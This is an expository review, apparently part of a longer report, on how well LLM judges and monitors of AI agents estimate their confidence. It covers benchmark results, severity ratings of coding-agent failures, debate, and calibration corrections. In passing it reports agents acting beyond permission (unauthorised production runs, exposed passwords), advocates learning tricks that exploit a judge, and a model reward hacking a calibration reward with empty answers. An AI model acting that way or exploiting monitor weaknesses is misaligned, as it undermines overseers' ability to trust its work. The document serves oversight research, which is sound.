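Michael and colleagues devised a test that comes close to holding accuracy fixed. Given a person's sex and current age, the model predicts the age at which they will die, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. Five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models predicted almost equally well, with success rates of 54.2% and 52.8% respectively (the best possible was 56.8%). But the reasoning models, which were the stronger group, estimated their own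 uncertainty better, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

Calibration also varied with difficulty. When a prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their true chance of success was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and a true chance of success of 92%. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Part of it is a statistical artefact, because any noisy estimate of the chance of being right will tend to be too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest. A judge that looks well calibrated on easy cases may therefore be badly overconfident on hard ones, where oversight matters most.

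ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, tested newer models. Fifteen of them answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and wrote the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

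Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of any model, both 0.103. However, the outcome in this test is whether the model's own answer is right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy and the uncertainty term differs between models. An accurate model therefore gets a good Brier score partly for being accurate. Skill scores, which can be calculated from the published figures, correct for this:

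| | Accuracy | Brier | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.48 |

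The tie between Opus and Gemini disappears because Gemini's Brier score depends more on its accuracy. The paper's finding that larger models are better calibrated also looks weaker, since the small GPT-5 Nano matches the full GPT-5. Nano gave no usable answer to 19% of the questions, and the researchers counted each of these as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design. Claude still improves between versions. The skill score rose from 0.13 for Opus 4.1 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and 0.44 for Opus 4.6, and the Sonnet models improved in the same way. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

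These results may not apply to judging. A quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, so a model could get part of its skill score just by recognising such questions and writing 25%. Judging requires a different ability, noticing a particular mistake in a plausible answer. The human result comes from one person, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

### Severity ratings

The largest recent test of models as judges is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026). Apollo, a safety research organisation, planted a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, in each of 2,904 records of coding agents at work. It then had 16 models read the records and rate the severity of what went wrong from 1 to 10, but did not ask them for probabilities.

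"Calibration" here means that a judge's ratings match a reference scale. Apollo Research measured this by the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings, and used rank correlation to check whether the judge put the cases in the right order. A reliability diagram, a Brier score or an ECE would make no sense here, because a rating of 7 is not a 70% probability that something will happen, and there is no outcome *y* to compare it with.

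A severity rating also hides uncertainty. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an action was harmless (severity 1) and a 40% chance that it was very serious (severity 9). The judge minimises its expected distance from the true severity by answering 1, even though an overseer would want to know about the 40% chance. The judge could report that chance by giving the probability that the severity is at least 7, for example, and researchers could then test the calibration of such probabilities in the usual way.

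The best single judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were off by about 0.9 points on average, and the rank correlation between Opus and the reference was 0.90. But judges can rank cases similarly and still score them very differently, as two examples from the study show. In one, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production process without permission. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

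| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| *Reference* | *8* | *2* |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If ratings of 7 or more triggered a human review, GPT-5.5 would send both cases to a person and Opus 4.8 would send neither. Across the dataset, the Claude models often identified a violation but lowered their rating because the work seemed internal or nothing had broken. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did this the least, although their average ratings were still at or below the reference. A threshold that suits one judge therefore can't simply be reused for another.

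The reference that judges were scored against came from language models. Apollo Research used several models in several stages, told them which failure had been planted, and refined the process until its results matched the researchers' own view in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. That agreement is reassuring, but a judge still scores well by agreeing with other models, so any bias they share would go unnoticed. The study also provides little evidence about the worst cases, because only 45 records had a severity of 10.

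### Do models trust their own work too much?

Apollo Research found that models from the same company make similar mistakes. The rank correlation between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 was 0.93, higher than either model's correlation with the reference. The correlation between models' errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging judges from different companies consistently worked better than asking one judge repeatedly, because repetition removes a judge's random variation but leaves its bias.

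None of these studies tests whether a model is especially overconfident when judging its own work, though this is plausible because it would tend to miss the mistakes it had made. The models in *ConfidenceBench* rated only their own answers, and those in the HaluEval test rated only answers supplied to them, so a comparison couldn't separate the effect of authorship from that of question difficulty. A direct test would give a judge its own answers and other models' answers to the same questions, with the same share correct in each set, and compare the probabilities it assigned to the wrong ones. Evidence that judges prefer their own output is not enough to show this overconfidence, because a judge can prefer one answer to another without being overconfident about it.

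### People and models after an argument

The best-known measurements of human judges in debates come from Khan and colleagues (2024). They recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were also better calibrated in debates, and they remained more accurate in debates however many of their least confident judgments the researchers discarded. Because the judges were trained and selected, their results probably represent careful people rather than most people.

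Carro and colleagues reported results for a broader group in October 2026. Across five experiments, 507 people recruited online each chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific topic, such as supersonic aircraft, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy in a consultancy, and answered again. Several models did the same task. The main results for single judges were:

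| Judge | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.1 → 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.5 → 89.8 |
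| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 96.1 → 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | 94.6 → 95.4 |

Hearing one side made people much more confident but no more accurate. Debate raised both their confidence and their accuracy, and accuracy rose more. So persuasive arguments can make people more overconfident, and an opposing argument seems to limit this effect.

The models' confidence hardly changed. Claude became more overconfident after both debate and consultancy because its accuracy fell more than its confidence. GPT-5.2 went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident because its accuracy rose. On average, the models' confidence stayed within six points of their accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence was appropriate here mainly because the questions were easy for it. Its average confidence was about 89% both here and on JudgeBench, but it was right 86% of the time on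 these statements before the debate and only 50% of the time on JudgeBench.

The table gives only averages, and Carro and colleagues don't report a Brier score or an ECE, so individual confidences could still be badly wrong. The human results are also hard to read as probabilities, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Someone who was guessing might reasonably have marked 10, although their probability of being right would be 50%. Changes in people's confidence are therefore easier to interpret than its level.

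People's confidence helped identify which of their judgments were more likely to be right. After the debates, their judgments were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when confidence was 85 or higher, as it was for just over a quarter of judgments. Read as a probability, though, confidence in that range was at least ten points too high.

Carro and colleagues conclude that models' confidence is less trustworthy, because it followed what the model believed beforehand rather than what was correct. They instructed some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then combined both kinds in panels. After the debate, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well among the judges with true beliefs, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89. Among those with false beliefs, the AUROCs were 0.10 to 0.37, so these judges were more confident when they were wrong.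 Agreeing with the assigned belief added 10 points of confidence, while being correct added 3.5.

These models had been told to adopt a point of view, so their confidence may have been part of the role. The contrast with people is also less clear than it seems. After the debates, people had about the same average confidence whether they had started with a false general belief (70) or a true one (66), but the first group was right 44% of the time and the second 70%.

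Smaller models gave the clearest cases of misplaced confidence, and did so without any instruction. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after it read debates, while its confidence stayed above 93. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. An overseer who saw only the confidence scores could not have known that so many verdicts depended on the order of the arguments.

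Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness by having consultants and debaters write several arguments and use the most convincing one. Model judges became less accurate as consultants, who argue unopposed, became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the judges were any less confident when they made errors.

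## Can a judge's probabilities be corrected without retraining it?

Many judges are overconfident in a fairly regular way, and a regular error is easy to correct. Nearly all the judges that Tian and colleagues tested were about equally confident, regardless of how often they were right. *Post-hoc calibration* uses cases with known outcomes to check how often a judge is right at each stated probability, then adjusts its later probabilities to match. This doesn't change the judge, so it works even on a model that people can only use through a company's service.

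### Three standard corrections

Each correction is a function *g* that takes the judge's stated probability *p* and returns a new one. Two of the three work with log-odds,

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which are 0 when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a number *T*, the temperature:

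*g*(*p*) = σ(logit(*p*) / *T*).

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. The usual choice of *T* is the value with the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. The extreme judge in the four-judge example gives a probability of 0.95 when 80% of the answers are correct. The log-odds of 0.95 are ln 19 ≈ 2.944 and those of 0.8 are ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the temperature that turns 0.95 into 0.8 is *T* = 2.944 / 1.386 ≈ 2.12. The same temperature turns 0.05 into 0.2, so it gives the extreme judge the same probabilities as the softened one.

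Temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 where it is, so it can't correct a judge that is too lenient. Suppose that 60% of the answers a judge gives 0.9 are correct, but only 10% of those it gives 0.5. No temperature will lower the 0.5. *Platt scaling* adds a second number that can:

*g*(*p*) = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*).

Here *a* multiplies the log-odds, as 1/*T* does, and *b* shifts them all by the same amount. For the lenient judge, *a* ≈ 1.18 and *b* ≈ −2.20 correct both values.

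Both methods have trouble with judges that give probabilities of 0 or 1, because the log-odds are then infinite and the probabilities have to be clipped first. If a judge is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 1, and those 1s are clipped to 0.999999, a temperature of about 10 corrects them. That temperature would also turn a 0.9 into 0.55, whether or not the 0.9 needed correcting.

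*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a formula. It picks the function that minimizes Σ(*g*(*p*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² over the labelled cases, with the single condition that *g* never decreases. In practice, it replaces each stated value with the observed frequency and merges neighbouring values whose frequencies are in the wrong order:

| Stated *p* | Cases | Correct answers | Observed frequency | Corrected *p* |
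|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

This flexibility can help. In the first reliability table, 70% of the answers the judge gave a probability of 0.9 were correct, as were 60% of those it gave 0.6. A temperature of 2.59 corrects the 0.9 to 0.7 but also lowers the 0.6, which was already accurate, to 0.54. Isotonic regression gets every value right, but with few labels it also fits chance variation.

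*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) examined how many labels a flexible correction needs before it outperforms a simple one, using ratings from 1 to 5. With 100 labels, a straight-line correction and a small neural network had similar average errors, but the straight line reproduced the spread of ratings better. With 1,500 labels, the network's average error was 0.32 points, compared with 0.36 for the straight line. But Morandi simulated the judge and gave it a curved bias that no straight line can fit. With a real judge, the network could need many more labels to outperform the straight line, or could never do so.

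Collecting more labels of the same kind may not help much. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting judges' 1-to-5 ratings to match people's, with GPT-5 and Kimi K3 among the judges. For corrections fitted in one go, ten times as many labels reduced the average error by only 4.3%. The task made more difference than the number of labels. Every method did badly on a benchmark that uses a new rubric for each question, and the researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each task.

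### What a correction to the score leaves unchanged

Let *S*⁺ be the judge's score for a random correct answer and *S*⁻ its score for a random wrong one. Then

AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

If *g* is strictly increasing, *g*(*S*⁺) and *g*(*S*⁻) are in the same order as *S*⁺ and *S*⁻, and they are tied exactly when the original scores are tied. Neither term changes, so AUROC stays the same.

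The resolution term stays the same too, because a strictly increasing function never merges two different scores, so the same cases stay grouped together. Published figures may still change slightly if scores cross the edges of bins. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is whenever *a* is positive. Any improvement they make to the Brier score therefore comes from better reliability.

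Isotonic regression is the exception, because it can merge levels. In the table above, merging 0.7 and 0.8 lowers the resolution term from 0.0156 to 0.0139 but raises AUROC from 0.596 to 0.620. This happens because AUROC penalizes groups that the judge ranks in the wrong order, whereas resolution counts any difference between groups, whatever their order. With 20 cases per level, the reversal could easily be due to chance, in which case merging discards no real information.

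If the slope *a* in Platt scaling falls to 0, every answer gets the same probability and the judge's information about how the answers differ is lost. Morandi suggests treating a fitted slope below about 0.3 as a sign that the judge barely follows human ratings and that no correction will fix it. That rule doesn't carry over to slopes fitted on log-odds. A judge that gives probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and is right 80% of the time would get a slope of 0.2, even though its verdicts are informative.

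The same limit appears with real judges. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, the best correction methods cut the typical gap between the judges' scores and human ratings by about a third, but the median rank correlation between the two stayed at 0.494.

### Does a correction carry over to a new domain?

A developer may have labels for mathematics answers but want to use the judge on code. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a September 2026 audit, tested how well corrections based on one domain work in another. It covered eight domains: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summaries, code, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small language model answered 40 questions in each. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and scored the model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness.

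Each *transfer* applies one judge's correction from a source domain to a target domain. The researchers fitted the correction on 24 source questions and measured the Brier score on 24 target questions. They reserved the other 16 target questions for fitting corrections on the target domain itself. Each judge had 8 × 7 = 56 pairs of source and target domains, so the eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers. Four somewhat larger judges added 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, and a repeat of the main test on a second model's answers added 448. In total, there were 13 judges and 1,176 transfers.

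These are the results for the 448 main transfers, where "made worse" means that the correction raised the Brier score:

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% | 0.611 |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | 0.611 |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% | 0.588 |
| Isotonic | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% | 0.589 |
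| Temperature | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | 0.611 |
| Platt | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | 0.599 |

The audit's summary contrasts the share made worse by Platt scaling fitted elsewhere (34%) with the share made worse by temperature scaling fitted on the target (9%). These results differ in both the method and the labels. Using target labels greatly reduced the share made worse by Platt scaling, from 34% to 12%. For temperature scaling, the share fell from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely.

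Platt scaling probably transfers poorly to new domains because it learns the source domain's base rate, the share of answers that are correct. In a fifth of the source fits, its slope fell almost to zero, so it gave every answer in the new domain a probability roughly equal to the old domain's base rate. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it cannot learn a base rate. Platt scaling also did worse in a separate test of decisions, where it made the decisions worse.

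The 9% is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a correction fitted on the target domain doesn't depend on the source, so its 448 transfers are 64 pairs of judge and domain, each counted seven times, and the 9% is six of those pairs. Second, the judges' uncorrected scores were worse than always answering 0.5. Their average Brier score was 0.414, and replacing every score with 0.5 would have lowered it to 0.25, about as much of an improvement as temperature scaling made. The best correction only lowered it to 0.243. The judges' AUROC was 0.611 even though they could see a reference answer, so their scores carried little information for a correction to preserve.

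A correction fitted on another domain can do more harm to a better judge. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a score of 0.299 (lower is better), and Platt scaling from another domain made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and Platt scaling from another domain raised its score by 0.052, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Fitting the Platt scaling on 16 labels from the target domain instead lowered the score by 0.052, to 0.180, and made none of the eight domains worse. The size of the effect is uncertain because this is one judge with 24 test questions per domain, but these results are a reason to check a Platt correction from another domain before applying it to a strong judge.

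### Why there is no guarantee without labels

The audit examined whether the difference between the two domains' base rates could warn developers of harm from Platt scaling. The paper calls this difference the accuracy gap, meaning the accuracy of the answers and not of the judge. The gap's correlation with the harm was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers.

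An example in the paper shows that the gap alone can't determine the calibration error. A judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the other half, and is perfectly calibrated on the source domain. In one new domain, nothing changes. In another, 75% of the answers given 0.25 are correct, and 25% of those given 0.75 are correct. Half the answers are correct in all three domains, so the gap is zero in both new domains, but the average calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

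Nor could a cleverer method do without labels altogether. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose that every case in the new domain looks the same and gets the same score, and that the share of correct answers is either 25% or 75%. Without labels, a method sees identical data in both situations, so it must return the same probability *q* in both.
2. The distances from *q* to 0.25 and to 0.75 add up to at least 0.5, so in one of the two situations *q* is off by at least 0.25.

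A judge's probabilities can be corrected without labels from the target domain if certain assumptions hold. One common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the source cases that most resemble the target domain. It works when similar answers are equally likely to be correct in both domains and the source contains every kind of case that the target does. The audit's domains did not meet the second condition. A simple classifier could typically tell source questions from target questions perfectly, so there were no suitable source cases to weight more heavily, and weighted Platt scaling did no better than the plain version. Another method assumes that only the base rate has changed, and it made 49% of transfers worse.

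So it is worth labeling at least a few cases from the domain where the judge will be used, although such labels are often scarce in real oversight.

### Reading the judge's hidden states

A correction can raise resolution only if it uses information that the stated probability doesn't contain. One possible source is the judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. These may contain signs of doubt that the stated probability doesn't reflect.

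*Calibrating LLM Judges* (December 2025) uses a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. The probe reads a middle layer at the last token of the judge's reply. The researchers chose the weights to minimize the Brier score, with *y* equal to 1 when the judge's verdict was right. They trained on a collection of about 23,000 labelled comparisons and then tested the probes on two other benchmarks:

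| Judge | ECE on JudgeBench, stated → probe | ECE on RewardBench, stated → probe | AUROC on JudgeBench, stated → probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 | 0.468 → 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 | 0.580 → 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 | 0.692 → 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.127 → 0.126 | 0.019 → 0.192 | 0.645 → 0.620 |

On JudgeBench, the probes mainly improved reliability. AUROC rose by only about one percentage point on average across the seven judges with published figures, so the hidden states did little to help separate right verdicts from wrong ones, even though they gave the probes access to much more than a single number.

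On RewardBench, where the judges are right much more often, the probe had a higher ECE than the stated confidence for all eight judges tested. The researchers attribute this to caution and suggest that caution suits safety-critical uses. The higher error looks more like the problem the audit found, in which a correction fitted to a judge's accuracy in one setting is used in another. An underconfident judge would also send people many cases that don't need review.

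Probes take less compute than repeated sampling because they need one reply instead of ten. But they require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give, and a new version of the judge may need a new probe.

### Adding weaker judges

A second judge's verdict also adds information, even if that judge is less accurate. Suppose that a strong judge is right 80% of the time and a weak one 65% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that half the answers are correct. When both judges accept an answer, it is correct 88% of the time. When the strong judge accepts an answer and the weak one rejects it, the answer is correct 68% of the time. The weak judge never changes the final verdict, so accuracy stays at 80%, but its verdicts split the strong judge's single confidence level into two, which raises the resolution term from 0.09 to about 0.10.

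Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that if we knew the exact probability of each outcome given all the judges' votes, adding a judge could never worsen the expected Brier score or log loss. The extra vote can only split cases that received the same votes into smaller groups, and it helps whenever it adds information about the answer that the other votes don't provide. Even a judge that is right 30% of the time is useful, because reversing its verdicts makes them right 70% of the time.

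With independent errors and a base rate of 0.5, the log-odds that an answer is correct are

Σ *v*ₖ × ln(*a*ₖ / (1 − *a*ₖ)),

where *a*ₖ is judge *k*'s accuracy and *v*ₖ is 1 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. A judge with an accuracy of 0.3 gets a weight of −0.85.

Real judges share many of their errors, so the formula counts the same evidence several times. Before any further correction, this made Li's results worse. On JudgeBench, the full panel of 38 judges had an accuracy of 73.9% and a Brier score of 0.229, while the three most accurate judges alone had 80.3% and 0.148.

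Li reports that the full panel outperforms the best five judges after a further correction to the combined score, with a log loss of 0.006 compared with 0.013 on one benchmark. These figures are hard to believe, because the same correction raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, which no smooth adjustment of one score should be able to do. The most likely explanation is that the better response is listed as the same option in nearly every pair, so the correction could learn to pick that option every time. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the judges. The theorem still holds, but it concerns the best possible use of the votes, and finding that use also requires labels.

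### Corrections within groups of cases

A judge can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated on recognizable kinds of cases. Suppose a judge compares pairs of responses, and when it gives a 0.8 probability that the first is better, the first is better 80% of the time. In half of these cases the first response is longer, and it is better 70% of the time, compared with 90% in the other half. A reliability diagram doesn't show this error, and no correction that uses only the score can fix it, because both groups have the same score. A correction that also uses length can replace the 0.8 with 0.7 or 0.9, which lowers the Brier score on these cases by 0.01. This is a gain in reliability within each group, but a gain in resolution across all the cases, because the corrected judge gives different probabilities to two groups it used to score the same.

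Calibration that holds within many groups at once is called *multicalibration*. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies it to three known biases of judges: favouring a response for its position, for its length, or for coming from the judge's own model family. The method subtracts one response's embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text, from the other's. A learning algorithm then searches this difference, together with the judge's stated confidence, for kinds of cases where the confidence is off, so the method doesn't need a list of groups.

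The paper proves a limit on the error that remains in any group. Part of the limit is the product of how much of the judge's error the embeddings miss and how much of the group's membership they miss, so it is small if either is small. The embeddings therefore don't have to show which model wrote a response, as long as they show where the judge goes wrong. If they miss both, the correction can leave a bias unchanged. Telling the algorithm which cases belong to the group removes this part of the limit.

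The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter judge and five sets of human preferences, with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons. The worst group's calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Naming the groups reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss fell by about 24%.

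The fall in log loss could come from better reliability alone. The rise in accuracy suggests that resolution improved too, but doesn't prove it, because a judge biased toward one verdict can gain accuracy from a simple shift like the *b* in Platt scaling. Comparing AUROC before and after the correction would test resolution more directly.

If resolution did improve, the correction may be doing part of the judging. It takes a summary of both responses as input and is trained on up to 59,000 labelled comparisons, which is enough to learn a good deal about what people prefer. Accuracy rose most on the largest datasets and only matched the best rival method on the smallest, which is consistent with this explanation. Training the same algorithm without the judge's confidence would show how much of the improvement depends on the judge. The labels are also people's preferences, not correct answers,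 so a correction fitted to them will reproduce any mistakes people make consistently.

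## What does fine-tuning a judge for calibration change?

Fine-tuning trains the judge itself on further examples, so it could improve resolution as well as reliability, whereas correcting the judge's scores can improve only reliability. Fitting a temperature takes far less compute than fine-tuning, so it is the natural baseline.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) needed a calibrated judge because they planned to use its confidence to train debaters. The debates were about short stories that the judge could not see. GPT-4-Turbo, their first choice of judge, gave overconfident probabilities that clustered near 0 and 1. It also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer in only half the cases.

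The judge was fine-tuned on the verdicts and confidences of human judges in 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier experiments. About 10% of those human verdicts were wrong. The training taught the judge to write a confidence, but the token probabilities of the debaters' names were the best calibrated, and they no longer clustered near 0 and 1.

The training objective probably explains this. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text, and for a debater's name that means minimizing log loss on the human verdict. Log loss is a proper score, so the token probability moves towards the share of similar transcripts in which people chose that debater. For the written number, the same training only teaches the judge to imitate the numbers people wrote.

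If the wrong labels are random, they only make the judge slightly too cautious. When 10% of verdicts are reversed at random, for example, a true probability *q* becomes a target of 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so a case that is certain gets 0.9. But people probably make most of their mistakes when a wrong answer has a persuasive advocate, and on those transcripts the judge learns to be confident in the wrong answer.

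Fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy as well as its calibration, on both debates and consultancies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. Fine-tuning also didn't teach the judge how far to trust a consultant. The fine-tuned judge sided with consultants 36% of the time at the start of the consultants' reinforcement-style training and 50% at the end, while its accuracy averaged 68% with no clear trend. If its accuracy was 68% at the start, it was accepting 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, which is too sceptical. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this happened because the consultants changed, from people and GPT-4-Turbo in the judge's training data to a much smaller Llama model in the experiment.

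An untuned GPT-4o also judged the same contestants. Across successive versions of the contestants, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that debaters learned arguments that persuade judges in general, while consultants learned tricks that worked on the one judge they trained against. Better calibration evidently did not protect that judge from a one-sided advocate. However, the judges were different models and were also trained differently, so we can't tell from these figures what the tuning contributed. The untuned GPT-4-Turbo would have been a better comparison.

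### Matching a distribution of preferences

A single human verdict per case hides disagreement. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge compares two responses, A and B, and estimates the share of people who would prefer B. If seven in ten people would prefer B, the judge should output 0.7. The outcome *y* is then a vote rather than a fact about correctness, so this method suits matters of taste better than questions with one right answer.

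There are two ways to train towards this target. With several votes per pair, supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to write their average. The loss treats the number as text, so it takes no account of 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than 0.1 is. With only one vote per pair, reinforcement learning pays the judge

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

for writing *p*, and nothing if the reply contains no readable number. The expected reward is highest when *p* equals the true share of votes, so single votes are enough. A log-loss version works in the same way, with probabilities clipped at 0.001.

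Li and colleagues gave both methods a budget of 50,000 votes, spread over 5,000 pairs for supervised training and 50,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, where the first column of figures is the mean squared distance between the judge's probability and the share of ten votes:

| Method | Distance from vote share | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
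| Token probability, untuned | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| The same, temperature scaled | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Reinforcement learning, log | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

If the Brier scores were computed against individual votes, each would equal the distance from the vote share plus a constant for how divided the votes are, and the gap between the two columns would be the same in every row. The gap ranges from 0.018 to 0.039, so the Brier scores must use the majority verdict instead, and ECE presumably does too. A judge that correctly reports a 70/30 split then looks underconfident, because the majority verdict always counts as correct.

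The distance column is the fairer test, and differences in it are differences in the ordinary Brier score. On Gemma, the best fine-tuned judge improved on the untuned one by 0.040, and temperature scaling alone achieved 0.032 of that. Since temperature scaling cannot change resolution, a simple correction to reliability could have achieved at least four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. For the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was about two thirds.

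Fine-tuning changed the verdicts, which temperature scaling can't do. Agreement with the majority rose by more than six points on Gemma. On Qwen, the untuned token probabilities favoured the same response in both orders for 65% of pairs. Temperature scaling didn't change that figure, while reinforcement learning with the Brier reward raised it to 90%. The training data contained each pair in both orders with the label reversed, so the judge learned this consistency directly from it.

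The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the researchers prompted to adopt randomly chosen personas, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's preferences rather than human judgment. On 1,000 pairs with human labels, the tuned Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but there is no figure for the untuned Gemma. The comparison between training methods is also confounded, because reinforcement learning, which did better, used ten times as many different pairs.

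The same doubt applies more strongly to Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, which trains a model to predict the scores GPT-5.4 will give its answers. About 160 examples were enough to improve the predictions, which were already well above chance before training. But "calibration" in that paper means agreement with GPT-5.4, so a model could be perfectly calibrated by this measure and still share all of GPT-5.4's mistakes.

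### Putting a Brier term in the reward

Where there is a correct answer, reinforcement learning usually pays 1 for getting it and 0 for missing it, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

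reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right. The models in this work rate their own answers, so the results bear on judges only indirectly.

An obvious worry is that a model could collect the calibration part of the reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. The algebra from the Brier score shows why this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

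*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

A model that reports its confidence honestly sets *q* = *p* and earns *p*². A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.64. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability truthfully.

Without the first term, an honest report earns −*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward, and it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score and ECE were perfect, but its accuracy was zero.

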